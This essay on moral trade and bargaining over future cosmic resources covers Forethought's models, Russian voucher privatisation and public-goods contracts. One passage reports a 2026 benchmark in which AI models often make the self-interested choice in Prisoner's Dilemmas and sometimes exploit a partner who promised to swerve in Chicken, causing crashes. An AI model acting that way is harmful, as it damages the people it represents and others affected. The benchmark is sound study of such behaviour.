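With linear preferences, a party that holds a fraction s of all resources can multiply what it gets by at most 1/s, so a party that starts with less has more to gain. The utilitarians with 1% of everything could therefore get up to 100 times as much, and they came very close to that in the galaxy division. If the majority also had linear preferences, it could gain at most about 1% and would have little reason to give up distant galaxies.

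Forethought thinks large gains from trade between linear views are unlikely, because the most efficient way to produce value is probably very specific on each view. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure might disagree about which experiences are best, or which kinds of brain produce the most pleasure from a given amount of matter, and each would then see little value in most of the other's galaxies.

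People with similar views can therefore have less to trade than people with distant ones. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is extremely important, but they worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have trouble trading because nobody can worship both gods in a single act, and any resources devoted to one god are unavailable for the other. Annie could make a deal with Claudia quite easily, for instance by holding her services in a forest that Claudia wants to protect. The ecologists and welfarists are an intermediate case, since they disagreed about the same animals but didn't care equally about each species.

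If groups with linear preferences can gain little from each other, each will end up with roughly the share it started with. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand has the relevant kind of altruistic preferences, such people might make up about one in a hundred of those with roughly linear preferences. Their share is higher in this group because few people today want galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Forethought adds that this advantage might disappear, because great wealth, or long reflection with the help of AI, could lead many other people to want galaxies too.

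These limits still allow larger gains when many people share a goal that each values a little, such as ending factory farming. They also assume that nobody makes threats, which could eliminate the gains.

### Would AI negotiators find and close the deals?

Ord's traders often fail to find each other and can't check whether the other side has kept its word. Forethought expects advanced AI to remove much of this difficulty. Huge numbers of AI delegates could search for deals with almost no effort, and superintelligence might make contracts that nobody can break. Even a perfect contract would not solve the problem of counterfactual trust, because the majority could claim to want the distant galaxies just to get more in exchange for them.

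Two experiments from 2026 offer some early evidence on how AI systems affect bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips, and only she knew what each colour was worth to her. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined. Players earned a bonus based on how much they gained.

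Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the model suggested a move the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players chose on each turn whether to use the help.

For comparison, the researchers used 72 groups from an earlier study, who had played without AI and achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gain. The results were as follows:

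| Help available | Change in the group's gain, in percentage points of the maximum | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI help. Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The comparison groups came from another study, so some of the difference could also reflect who took part.

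Zhu and colleagues think that people made the AI's offers worse by interfering with them. Players without AI tend to propose small, even swaps that feel fair but leave much of the possible gain unclaimed. When players changed the adviser's offer, they made the trade smaller about half the time, and most players ignored the coach. But this can't be the whole explanation, because players sent 71% of the adviser's offers unchanged, and the accepted offers that came from the adviser created almost as much value as the delegate's. Most of the difference came from the offers people made without help, which were better in games where a delegate was available. The researchers suggest that the delegate's offers improved the market for everyone, but also say that stronger players may have chosen to play those games by hand.

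The AI was responsible for some of the shortfall, since it achieved only 59.5% of the possible gain in simulations where it played all three roles. Newer models would probably do better. The game also left out what makes moral trade difficult, because every player wanted the same thing, money, and the software carried out each swap automatically.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 AI models cooperate when nothing forces them to, using 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one scenario, the model advises a defence minister who must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each country is better off building the weapons whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both build them than if both limit them. In most tests, a model played once against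 a copy of itself, without communicating.

The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time overall, but only 47% of the time in Prisoner's Dilemmas, where Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of games and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. When different models played each other, the overall rate was about 6 percentage points lower. When shown only the payoffs, without the story, the models made the self-interested choice in about 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. A delegate that negotiates only in terms of its client's payoffs might therefore be less cooperative than one that is also told what is at stake.

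The researchers then told six of the models that an institution was available to help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the success rate by 31 percentage points, from 62% to about 93%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points and made outcomes worse in some scenarios. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each would prefer the other to swerve. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% when the models had a contract, and to 26% when they could exchange messages. A model often drove straight on after learning that the other driver would swerve.

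This is weak evidence against assuming that contracts will be enough. The contracts were only extra text in the prompt, and no model had to keep its side of one, whereas Forethought has in mind contracts that a superintelligence could enforce. The models also could not negotiate terms, and most of the gains in the galaxy division would come from negotiation. Developers have released stronger models since, but Cobben and colleagues found no clear tendency for more capable models to cooperate more.

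## Which preferences are likely to be traded away?

Suppose two groups each end up with one star system out of a thousand. The first group wanted a safe and pleasant home, and now has one. The second wanted people to leave all thousand systems as they are, so it lost something it cared about when settlers took the other 999.

People who worry that a preference will be "traded away" may have either outcome in mind. In one, the preference is satisfied cheaply and its holder sells the resources she has left over. In the other, it goes unmet. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the holder would want to reverse the outcome if she knew everything relevant about it. The main candidates are these:

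| Preference | How its holder loses resources or influence | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable | She sells what she has no use for | Nearly everything she wanted |
| Risk-averse | She gives up part of the richest futures in return for safety | More security, and less influence if the future is rich |
| Impatient | She sells later resources to get earlier ones | What she wanted at the time of the sale |
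| That others leave something alone | Others go ahead unless she can stop them | Little, unless a few protected places are enough for her |
| For something a majority dislikes | The majority bans it | Nothing, unless she can buy or win an exemption |
| Interests of animals, future people and digital minds | They have no seat in the talks | Whatever someone with a seat will pay for |

### Selling a share of the richest futures

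The majority that kept the Milky Way and gave up every other galaxy had satiable preferences, so it lost nothing it wanted. Risk-averse people may make a similar trade even if they would always like to have more.

Forethought gives an example in which a woman and a man will each own half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. She has linear preferences. He has logarithmic preferences, so an even chance of 100 or 10 units is only as good to him as a guaranteed 31.6. They agree that he will pay her 30 units if the total is 200 and that she will pay him 8 if it is 20. He then has either 70 or 18, which is as good to him as a guaranteed 35.5, and her average rises from 55 units to 66.

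He accepts a drop in his own average from 55 to 44 in exchange for insurance against a poor future. He owns 90% of everything if the future turns out poor, but 35% instead of half if it turns out rich. Almost all the resources people might divide are in the rich futures, so deals like this would give the people who least mind risk most of the say over how to use those resources.

### Impatience

Impatient people can lose their share of the future without making any deal. Suppose two groups start out equally rich and both earn 5% a year. One spends the whole return and the other reinvests half of it. The savers own 92% of the combined wealth after one century and over 99.9% after three.

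Forethought thinks this process might favour altruists, who have reason to save because they can help more people later. But patient people with selfish or mistaken aims would do just as well, and the process may be too slow to matter if people make the most important decisions soon. Trade is quicker, because patient people can buy next century's resources from impatient people today.

The sellers get what they want at the time of the sale, but their older selves and their children have to live with the result and may not share their impatience. Forethought worries in particular about people who sell almost everything they will ever own in exchange for early consumption. Someone who makes a bad bargain today can often earn the money back by working, but that would no longer be possible after transformative AI.

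### Bargaining before and after getting rich

A small example shows how much the timing of a deal can matter. A household and an investor have to divide 1,000 units. The household values its first 10 units, which pay for a home, health care and free time, at 100 points each. It values each further unit at 0.1 points, because it would spend the extra on things it only mildly wants, such as a monument to itself. The investor has linear preferences, valuing every unit at 1 point.

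If neither would get anything without a deal, the Nash solution gives the household exactly 10 units. An eleventh unit would increase the household's gain by 0.01% and reduce the investor's by 0.1%, so the product of their gains would fall. The household gets 1,000 of a possible 1,099 points (91%), and the investor gets 990 of a possible 1,000 (99%).

Now suppose economic growth gives the household its 10 units before the talks begin, so it keeps them whether or not there is a deal. Neither side values any of the remaining 990 units more than another, so the Nash solution splits them evenly, even though the household cares far less about each of them than about each of its first 10. The household ends up with 505 units instead of 10.

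| | Household's units | Household's points | Investor's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| They bargain while the household is poor | 10 | 1,000 | 990 |
| They bargain once the household is rich | 505 | 1,049.5 | 495 |

The household would gain less than 5% by waiting, judged by its present standards, while the investor would lose half. But once the household has a home and takes it for granted, it may feel that it gave up everything it still wants in the early deal.

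If the household knew it would become rich anyway and could wait, it would demand at least 505 units now, because it could fall back on the later deal. It would accept 10 units only if it would otherwise go without a home, or if it didn't foresee what it would want.

### Do people want more of a good thing?

In some surveys, people offer to pay about the same amount however much there is to save. In a study from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. But when the economist Richard Carson reviewed tests of this kind in 1997, he found that in most of them people did offer more when there was more to save.

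Distance in time also seems to matter. In surveys of about 3,000 US households that Maureen Cropper and colleagues published in 1994, the typical respondent considered saving one life today as good as saving about 45 lives a hundred years from now. The psychologist Shane Frederick found in 2003 that the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, and that some wordings produce little or no preference for the present.

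If people do think this way, many of them would probably sell distant resources for little today. It is much harder to say what they would want if they were a million times richer, because the respondents had ordinary incomes. Someone who offers $80 for any number of birds may only be naming the amount she can spare for a good cause, so her answer is very weak evidence of what she would do with a second galaxy.

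The behaviour of rich people is slightly better evidence. Forethought finds very little correlation today between people's wealth and the proportion they spend on charity, and within rich countries the correlation may be negative. So far, people who can afford everything they need have mostly gone on to want other things for themselves. They may also want to outdo each other. In Forethought's example, two rivals each want more galaxy-sized works of art than the other has, so no amount of resources can satisfy both.

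The people Forethought has in mind would be much richer than a billionaire and would have AI advisers. Two people with similar values now could come to hold very different ones after long reflection with such advisers, so a survey of their present values might not predict well what either would later want.

### Earth for some, the cosmos for others

On a cosmic scale, the household's early deal would give Earth to people with *scope-insensitive* values, who care about having some of a good thing but hardly at all about how much of it exists. People with scope-sensitive values would get the rest of the universe.

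In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) defend a similar division. They would preserve Earth and some region around it for humans and other existing life. Everywhere else, they would have an advanced civilisation rearrange matter into whatever has the most moral value, for instance by rebuilding planets as giant happy minds. They leave open where to draw the boundary, what exactly to maximise outside it and how to live inside it.

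As in the galaxy division, neither side would give up much. Life on Earth would lose the chance to spread, and perhaps some astronomy and space travel, but people have so far launched only five probes that are leaving the Solar System.

Baum and Owe also see the division as a hedge. If someone told an AI to maximise happiness and it filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, Earth would survive as long as the boundary held. The division might also prevent a war between people who want to build such an AI and people who fear it would replace humanity. A strict maximiser would object that Earth could also be turned into something better. Baum and Owe have some sympathy for this argument and admit they can't definitively reject it.

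A practical difficulty is that the people on Earth would own almost nothing compared with their neighbours, so they would have to rely on the neighbours keeping their word for as long as the arrangement lasted.

Critics call such deals exploitation. They compare the buyers to someone who knows a drought is coming and buys a village's rivers before the villagers hear about it. The villagers sell gladly, and once the rain stops they depend on the buyer for water. People who sell galaxies cheaply may likewise not understand what anyone could do with a galaxy, or that their own descendants might want one.

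Defenders reply that the villagers would refuse to sell if they knew a fact they lack. Someone with scope-insensitive values needn't lack any facts. Suppose a religious order's only aim is to keep one relic safe. Its members could know exactly how many galaxies there are and still exchange their claims to all of them for a small protected zone and a promise that nobody will endanger the relic. It would be patronising to forbid the exchange on the grounds that they ought to want more.

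I think this reply works for the religious order, but few people have a single, fixed aim.

 

Most sellers would be partly like the order and partly like the villagers. A person may have no use for a galaxy and also wrongly expect to die before anyone can reach one. Better information would correct her mistake about dying, but she would still have no use for a galaxy.

Views she might reach only after long reflection are harder to deal with. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of such reflection senseless, or would see their more reflective selves as alien. A rule that followed the wishes of those imagined selves would override what people actually want.

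### Russia's vouchers

In the early 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that were equal, tradable claims on state industry. Forethought treats the result as a warning. It says most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Other sources support only part of this account.

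According to Supyan's *Privatization in Russia*, there were about 150 million vouchers, each with a face value of 10,000 rubles. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) report that people paid a fee of about 5 cents for each voucher and had collected almost 97% of them by the end of January 1993. A holder could bid for shares in a company, put the voucher into an investment fund or sell it.

The price was certainly low. During the first auctions, from December 1992 to June 1993, a voucher cost less than $10. Boycko and colleagues calculate that at this price the whole of Russian industry was worth $5 billion to $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. ZIL, a maker of trucks and limousines with more than 100,000 employees, came out at about $16 million. (The auctions had not yet included the most valuable companies, which were in natural resources.)

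But most Russians seem not to have sold their vouchers. According to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*, 30% sold them for cash and an estimated 46% invested them. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* counts about 500 active funds, which collected 23.2% of all vouchers.

Ignorance may not explain the low price either. Boycko and colleagues estimate that Russian manufacturers had a market value of about $100 per employee, compared with $100,000 in the United States. Outdated factories might account for a factor of ten, which leaves a factor of 100 unexplained. A shortage of money cannot plausibly explain it, because perhaps $15 billion left Russia in 1992 and foreigners were free to bid. Boycko and colleagues conclude that buyers expected workers, managers and the state to take about 99% of what should have gone to outside shareholders. Workers could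 raise their own wages, managers could sell company property to their private businesses, and the state could tax or even renationalise the company.

Political news moved the price, as this explanation would predict. The voucher doubled in value after President Yeltsin won a referendum in April 1993, and it was worth more than $20 by November, after he had dissolved parliament. The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked* describes a fall from nearly 50,000 rubles to 20,000 in the spring of 1994, then a rise of nearly 16,000 in one day when the mayor of Moscow changed his mind about vouchers. People who sold in early 1993 missed a large gain, but they could not have counted on it.

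The publisher's summary of *Privatizing Russia*, by Boycko and colleagues, describes them as key participants in the reform, so they are not neutral observers. According to the summary, 40 million Russians owned shares by July 1994. Supyan gives a similar number but writes that people had no effective way to use their vouchers, and that many who had hoped for dividends and a better standard of living were disappointed.

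Some of the later fortunes came from sources other than cheap vouchers. The mining giant Norilsk Nickel changed hands in a separate programme, in which banks lent the government money against company shares and kept the shares when it couldn't repay (McKinney 2020, *Voucher Privatization*). Insiders also had an advantage within the voucher programme. In about 78% of companies, workers chose an option that let them and their managers buy 51% of the shares at a low price, usually before outsiders could bid.

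Forethought imagines the US government giving every citizen a tradable certificate for a fraction of some stars. If the Russian case is a guide, the price would depend on whether people expected anyone to honour an ordinary citizen's certificate. The certificate would be worth more to a buyer with the lawyers and connections to defend it, so ownership could become concentrated even if every seller understood what she was selling.

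Forethought suggests that sellers might have to pass a test of understanding, and that a court or a later AI model could cancel a deal that was unwise given what the parties could have known at the time. It also suggests that the law could stop people from committing more than, say, 10% of their eventual claims. The cap would limit the damage from a mistake whatever its cause, but it would also prevent the religious order from selling galaxies it really doesn't want. Neither the test nor the cap would do much about a government that fails to honour the certificates.

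### Wanting others to leave space alone

Some people want the whole cosmos to stay roughly as it is. Baum and Owe describe philosophers who see value in natural processes even where there is no life. Baum and Owe are sceptical of this view, and think that turning dead planets into something like Earth would clearly be good.

A person who wants the cosmos left untouched can't satisfy that preference with her own share, because it concerns what everyone else does. Her prospects depend mostly on what happens if there is no deal. If anyone may settle an empty galaxy, nobody needs her consent, so she would have to buy galaxies to keep them empty. She would be competing with people who have linear preferences, and 1% of the world's wealth would protect roughly 1% of the galaxies. If settlement required everyone's consent, she would get her favourite outcome without a deal, and the others would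 have to persuade her to give it up.

Whether a preference is traded away also depends on whether its holder would accept part of what she wants. Baum and Owe propose nature reserves in space, similar to national parks, around places of special importance. Someone who mainly wants to save the most remarkable places could get nearly all she wants with others giving up little, but no number of reserves would satisfy someone who thinks that a single settlement spoils the cosmos.

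She might also refuse to sell at any price. Psychologists call a value *protected* or *sacred* when people won't trade it for money or other ordinary goods. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published experiments in which Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees judged imaginary peace deals. When a deal required participants to give up something they held sacred, such as land or the right of return, adding money made them angrier and more supportive of violence. They objected less when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

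People with protected values are thus unlikely to sell them, and more likely to lose because others outvote or ignore them. It is unclear how long such values would last if people became much richer. The participants were defending land and rights that their communities had fought over for decades, and few people today feel as strongly about distant galaxies.

### What a majority can ban

Suppose a ban gives 90 people 1 point each and takes 50 points from each of the other 10. It passes by 90 votes to 10, although the minority loses 500 points and the majority gains only 90. If the ten could trade for permission, each could give up 18 points to provide each of the 90 with something worth 2 points, and everyone would be better off than under the ban.

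Selling votes is illegal in most democracies, but Forethought notes that legislators routinely exchange support for each other's bills. The ten could offer their votes on another issue, and those votes would matter most if the other 90 were closely divided on it. Such a deal is less likely if people vote to show loyalty to their own social group, because they would then also lose something by conceding to an unpopular minority. A constitutional right would protect the minority better, since the majority would have to offer the minority something in return for its consent.

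### Parties without a seat

Animals, future people and perhaps digital minds have a great deal at stake in the bargaining but can't take part in it. Their interests affect the outcome only to the extent that the participants care about them.

Suppose better treatment for a population of digital minds would cost their owners 2 units of income. If some group would pay 3 units for it, the two sides can make a deal. If nobody would pay more than 1, there is no deal, even if the minds would gain a hundred times as much as the owners would lose.

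Animals can't win better treatment by protesting, though Forethought notes that many groups of people have. Greater human wealth has not made up for this disadvantage. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. People in rich countries could afford to treat farm animals much better, so a shortage of resources alone can't explain why they give the animals such low priority.

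Future people raise a further problem, because the deal may determine whether they exist. Someone who would never be born under one proposal can't complain about it, yet many views in population ethics imply that creating her would be good if her life were happy enough. Baum and Owe add that the parties would be choosing which kinds of beings to create, such as ordinary humans or minds designed to have as much moral value as possible. They think some form of representation by proxy may be the best anyone can do.

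A proxy for future people would need something to bargain with. A proxy who owned a tenth of all galaxies on their behalf could trade some of them for things future people would need, and one with a veto could hold out for better terms. A proxy who could only speak at the negotiations would depend on the other parties' sympathy.

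## Does it help if more people hold power?

The outcome may depend on how many people hold power, because weak sympathy counts for more when many people with resources share it. If treating digital minds better would cost their owners 2 units of income and no single buyer would pay more than 1, there is no deal. But if a thousand people would each pay a hundredth of a unit and could pay together, they would have 10 units, more than enough to cover the cost. Forethought published two models of this in 2026.

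### Nobles and peasants

A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020) illustrates this with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about herself as about all the peasants combined. Everyone's welfare grows with the logarithm of their income, so an extra coin adds 10,000 times as much to a peasant's welfare as to a noble's.

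A noble cares about any one peasant only a millionth as much as about herself, but a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to her. Giving away a coin gets her a hundredth of the value she gives up, so she keeps it. But if all thousand nobles give a coin each, every noble gets ten times the value of her own coin.

Every noble would therefore vote for a tax that none of them would pay voluntarily. On these numbers, the nobles would most like to be taxed at 45% of their incomes, which would raise a peasant's income to five and a half times its old level. Christiano thinks the argument supports redistribution of around 30% to 70%, but not 99%.

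The economist Milton Friedman made the same point in 1962, writing that we might all be "willing to contribute to the relief of poverty, provided everyone else did" (quoted by Forethought). Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who thought donations could help the poor just as well as taxes.

Some readers of Christiano's article doubted that real people resemble the nobles. One pointed out that the nobles are just charitable enough to want the tax but never charitable enough to give anything themselves, whereas real altruism varies a lot from person to person. Another thought that if people really wanted to end global poverty, governments would coordinate more on foreign aid than they do, so donors may mostly want to be seen as good people. (The same reader later conceded having forgotten the World Bank.)

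### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought applies the idea to a rich future in which each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

x is what she spends on basics such as food, shelter and personal luxuries. y is what she spends on an idiosyncratic good, which only she values. Forethought's example is simulated copies of herself. The last term, g, is what everyone together spends on a good they all value, such as new civilisations full of happy people. She values a dollar spent on her copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

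There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion, and Forethought compares three cases:

| Who controls the money | Basics | Private copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Everything else | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When a person has spent $x on basics, an extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to her utility. This falls to 0.025 at $400, and from then on she prefers to spend her money on copies of herself. The ruler therefore buys $400 of basics and nearly $100 trillion worth of copies. When the 10 billion people act separately, each has $10,000 and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies.

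If they coordinate, then for each dollar one person moves to the shared good, every other person moves a dollar too. Each dollar she moves therefore gives her 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice what a dollar of copies would. She spends only $100 on basics, because beyond that an extra dollar of them adds no more than 0.05, and puts the remaining $9,900 into the shared good.

We can write the condition for such a deal more generally. Suppose n equally rich people each value a dollar of their private good at a and a dollar of the shared good at b. If they all move a dollar, each loses a and gains nb, so the deal is worth making only if

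n > a/b.

Coordination helps the shared good only if the number of people exceeds the ratio of private to shared value, which is 5 billion in this example. With perfect coordination, 4 billion people would still spend nothing on the shared good, while 6 billion would spend nearly everything on it. The change is this abrupt because both values are linear.

The gain also grows with the number of people. If a million people each value their private goods a thousand times as much as the shared good, each can get a thousand times more value if they all switch to the shared good. Few hybrid goods could match that. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

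The condition assumes equal wealth, and the number of people can be misleading when wealth is unequal. If everyone gives the same proportion of what they own, someone who owns half of everything gets only two dollars of the shared good for each dollar she gives. She would join only if she valued the shared good at least half as much as her private one, however many other people took part. If people in a population of a million, including her, valued their private good 1,000 times as much as the shared one, the others could still make a deal without her, but her half of the wealth would all go to copies of herself.

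People may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values a dollar spent on his nation a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on something everyone values. Of 10 billion people, one billion are compatriots who agree with him. A deal with only his compatriots is worth ten times as much to him as a deal with everyone, so he chooses the smaller deal.

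### Letting the others pay

In the 10-billion-person example, each person's utility is 260 when they act separately and 505 when they coordinate. But if one person keeps her money while everyone else pays, which economists call *free-riding*, she gets about 755. She has her basics and her copies, and the loss of her $9,900 has almost no effect on the shared good. Everyone faces the same temptation, and if everyone gives in, they are all back at 260.

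Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, points out that people may also refuse to contribute because they expect too few others to join them. In his example, a town has to build a dike six feet high before a river floods. If enough others turn up, a resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. If too few turn up, the river floods the town anyway, and anyone who helped has wasted effort worth 100. Even someone who would never take advantage of her neighbours might therefore stay at home if she expects the dike to fail.

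Under an *assurance contract*, people promise to contribute, but nobody has to pay or work unless enough of them sign. This removes the fear of wasted effort, but residents are still tempted to stay at home and collect 950. The mayor could remove that temptation too by having the contract take effect only if every resident signs, because then nobody could get a dike without helping. But a single refusal, or even a rumour of one, would then leave the town flooded.

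Requiring 90% of people to sign, instead of everyone, makes the contract less fragile, but it gives people a reason to hope that their own signature won't be needed. Forethought works through an example in which each signatory pays $1 if at least 90% of the population signs. Suppose there are 100 million people, and each values a dollar spent on the shared good at a hundred-thousandth of a dollar spent on herself. If the contract succeeds, at least $90 million goes to the shared good, which is worth at least $900 to each person who paid $1.

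It almost never succeeds. A signature matters only if it is the one that brings the total up to 90%. Even if the others sign at the rate that makes this most likely, the chance is about 1 in 7,500. A 1 in 7,500 chance of getting $900 is worth 12 cents, and she would have to pay her dollar about half the time. So people sign slightly less often than the contract needs, and it succeeds about one time in a thousand. (Forethought's article gives 0.001%, but its own equation gives about 0.1%.)

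If people valued the shared good a hundred times more, the same small chance would be worth $12, and the contract would succeed about 99% of the time. So these contracts can work in huge populations, but only when the gains are enormous. In a group of 1,000 where each person would get $9 for $1, Forethought finds the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

Forethought assumes that everyone signs with the same probability. Tabarrok shows that outcomes in which exactly the required number of people sign are also stable, because each signatory knows that the contract would fail without her. To reach such an outcome, the 100 million people would have to agree on which 10 million may free-ride, and everyone would want to be a free-rider.

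Tabarrok's proposal, the *dominant assurance contract*, pays people who signed if too few others did. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of someone asked to pledge $80 toward a good worth $100 to her. If the contract needs her signature, she gains $20 by pledging when the others pledge too, and receives a bonus when they don't. The essay also reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which these contracts increased contributions to public goods.

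The contract works best if the organiser knows what the good is worth to each person and requires everyone to sign. When Tabarrok assumes that these amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each person knows only their own, the organiser's most profitable contract succeeds just half the time in a large group, even if the good costs nothing to make. Forethought adds that the bonus does nothing about the main temptation, which is to let others pay, because someone who expects the others to pay doesn't expect to collect the bonus.

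These difficulties extend beyond one type of contract. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that if everyone has to agree to a project and each person alone knows what it is worth to them, the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows.

*Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2010) shows that the problem can arise even when everyone knows everyone's preferences. In one example, two people can join a scheme that divides the cost of a public good efficiently, but each would rather stay out and enjoy what the other pays for. The first person gets a utility of 4.2 if both join and 5.2 if only she stays out, while the second gets 5.8 and 6.1. As the number of people grows, fewer combinations of preferences and wealth make everyone want to join such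 a scheme.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that even very small costs of taking part can ruin an otherwise efficient agreement. When Hong and Lim (2016) tested this model with people in a laboratory, the results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups. No one knows how well this finding carries over to billions of people advised by AI.

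### Could AI solve the problem?

*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that these contracts raise little money because the organiser can rarely identify many people who value the good above some minimum. An advanced AI might be able to estimate what each person would pay. The organiser could then offer a contract only to people who would accept it, and make the contract depend on every signature.

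Forethought was initially optimistic about this, but thinks that advanced technology could also create new ways to free-ride. Suppose a person knows that someone will soon offer her a contract to fund a shared good. She could alter her mind so that she no longer cares about the good. The organiser would see that she would refuse and leave her out, and the others would pay for the good she used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would pay for it.

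The organiser could threaten to cancel the whole project if anyone who has ever cared about the good does not sign. This removes people's reason to change their values, but only if the organiser makes the threat before they change them. Each side would therefore have a reason to commit first. Forethought suspects the problem may have no solution. It has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, where people can see who paid earlier, and Saijo and Yamato's proof doesn't rule those out.

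Social pressure works in small communities, but Forethought doubts that it works beyond a few hundred or a few thousand people and therefore favours keeping a government that can tax its citizens. In the example, each person would vote for the tax because it would raise their utility from 260 to 505, and no one could get 755 at other people's expense.

A tax also takes money from people who don't value the good it funds. Forethought accepts this drawback because it sees no better method. It wants power to be widespread but opposes dividing the future among millions of independent states or letting owners do whatever they like with their own galaxies. Under either arrangement, nobody could make everyone contribute.

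A power to tax could also make voluntary deals easier, because it changes what happens if talks fail. In most of the impossibility proofs, a person who vetoes a deal goes without the public good but pays nothing. Grüner's *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy* assumes instead that if talks fail, people decide by majority vote and split the cost equally. Under that assumption, there may be efficient agreements that everyone prefers to the vote, because someone who expects to be taxed anyway has less to gain from holding out.

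### Other kinds of preference

The results so far depend on people valuing both their private goods and the shared good linearly. Forethought gives two reasons to expect this. It expects very rich people to have satisfied their other wants. It also argues that even if each extra good life adds less value the more of them there are in the universe, one person's galaxy is such a small part of the total that the value she adds is still roughly linear.

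Forethought also checked what happens under other preferences. The table shows the percentage of all resources that goes to the shared good, with numbers chosen to fit its formulas:

| Preferences | One ruler | Many people acting separately | Many people who coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in both goods (the example above) | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Diminishing returns: √x + 0.1√g, with 10,000 people | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% |
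| Private wants satisfied at 1 unit each, with 1,000 people and 1,500 units | 99.9% | 33% | 33% |
| A fixed 5% of every budget for the shared good | 5% | 5% | 5% |

When private spending has diminishing returns, spreading power among many people can reduce spending on a shared good if they can't coordinate. A single ruler is so rich that another copy of herself adds little, so she starts to spend on the shared good. Ten thousand people with a ten-thousandth of her wealth each still have plenty of private uses for it.

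In the third row, a ruler does better even than people who can coordinate. She keeps one unit for herself and gives away 1,499, while the thousand people keep a thousand units and have 500 left to give. This result holds only if they care so little about the shared good that n is still below a/b. If they cared more, they would spend everything on it. The advantage of having one ruler shrinks as wealth grows. With a million units instead of 1,500, the ruler would give 99.9999% and the thousand people 99.9%.

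The fixed 5% is harder to dismiss because it resembles how people behave today. Forethought notes that donors rarely give a much larger share of their income when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they thought. Coordination works by making the shared good cheaper for each contributor, so it doesn't increase contributions from people who spend the same proportion at any price.

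Forethought gives a possible explanation that models one person's spending as a Nash bargain between two parts of her: a selfish part that values only private goods and a moral part that values only the shared good. If both parts have preferences of the same form, the bargain splits her budget in fixed proportions. But if the moral part's preferences are linear and the selfish part's are logarithmic, the moral part's share rises as she gets richer.

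It is unclear how well the behaviour of today's donors predicts what people would do if power were widely shared. Donors can learn that a charity is effective, but few people have ever been told that 10 billion others will give if they do. But if donors mostly give to feel or look generous, as Christiano's reader suspected, that offer might not persuade them to give more either.

The model also requires people to share some values but not all. They need some agreement to have a shared good to fund, but if they agreed on everything they would not need a deal. Forethought is unconvinced that we should expect lasting moral agreement just because nearly everyone today values health, wealth and autonomy. These things are useful for almost any purpose, so people who all value them can still want completely different futures.

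People could also coordinate on something bad or useless. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers and leaving vast regions of space empty, and it might have preferred that people in those cases spent the money on themselves. It expects such cases to be outweighed by better ones, since most people's values don't directly conflict. (A group that openly shares a value also gives outsiders something to threaten.)

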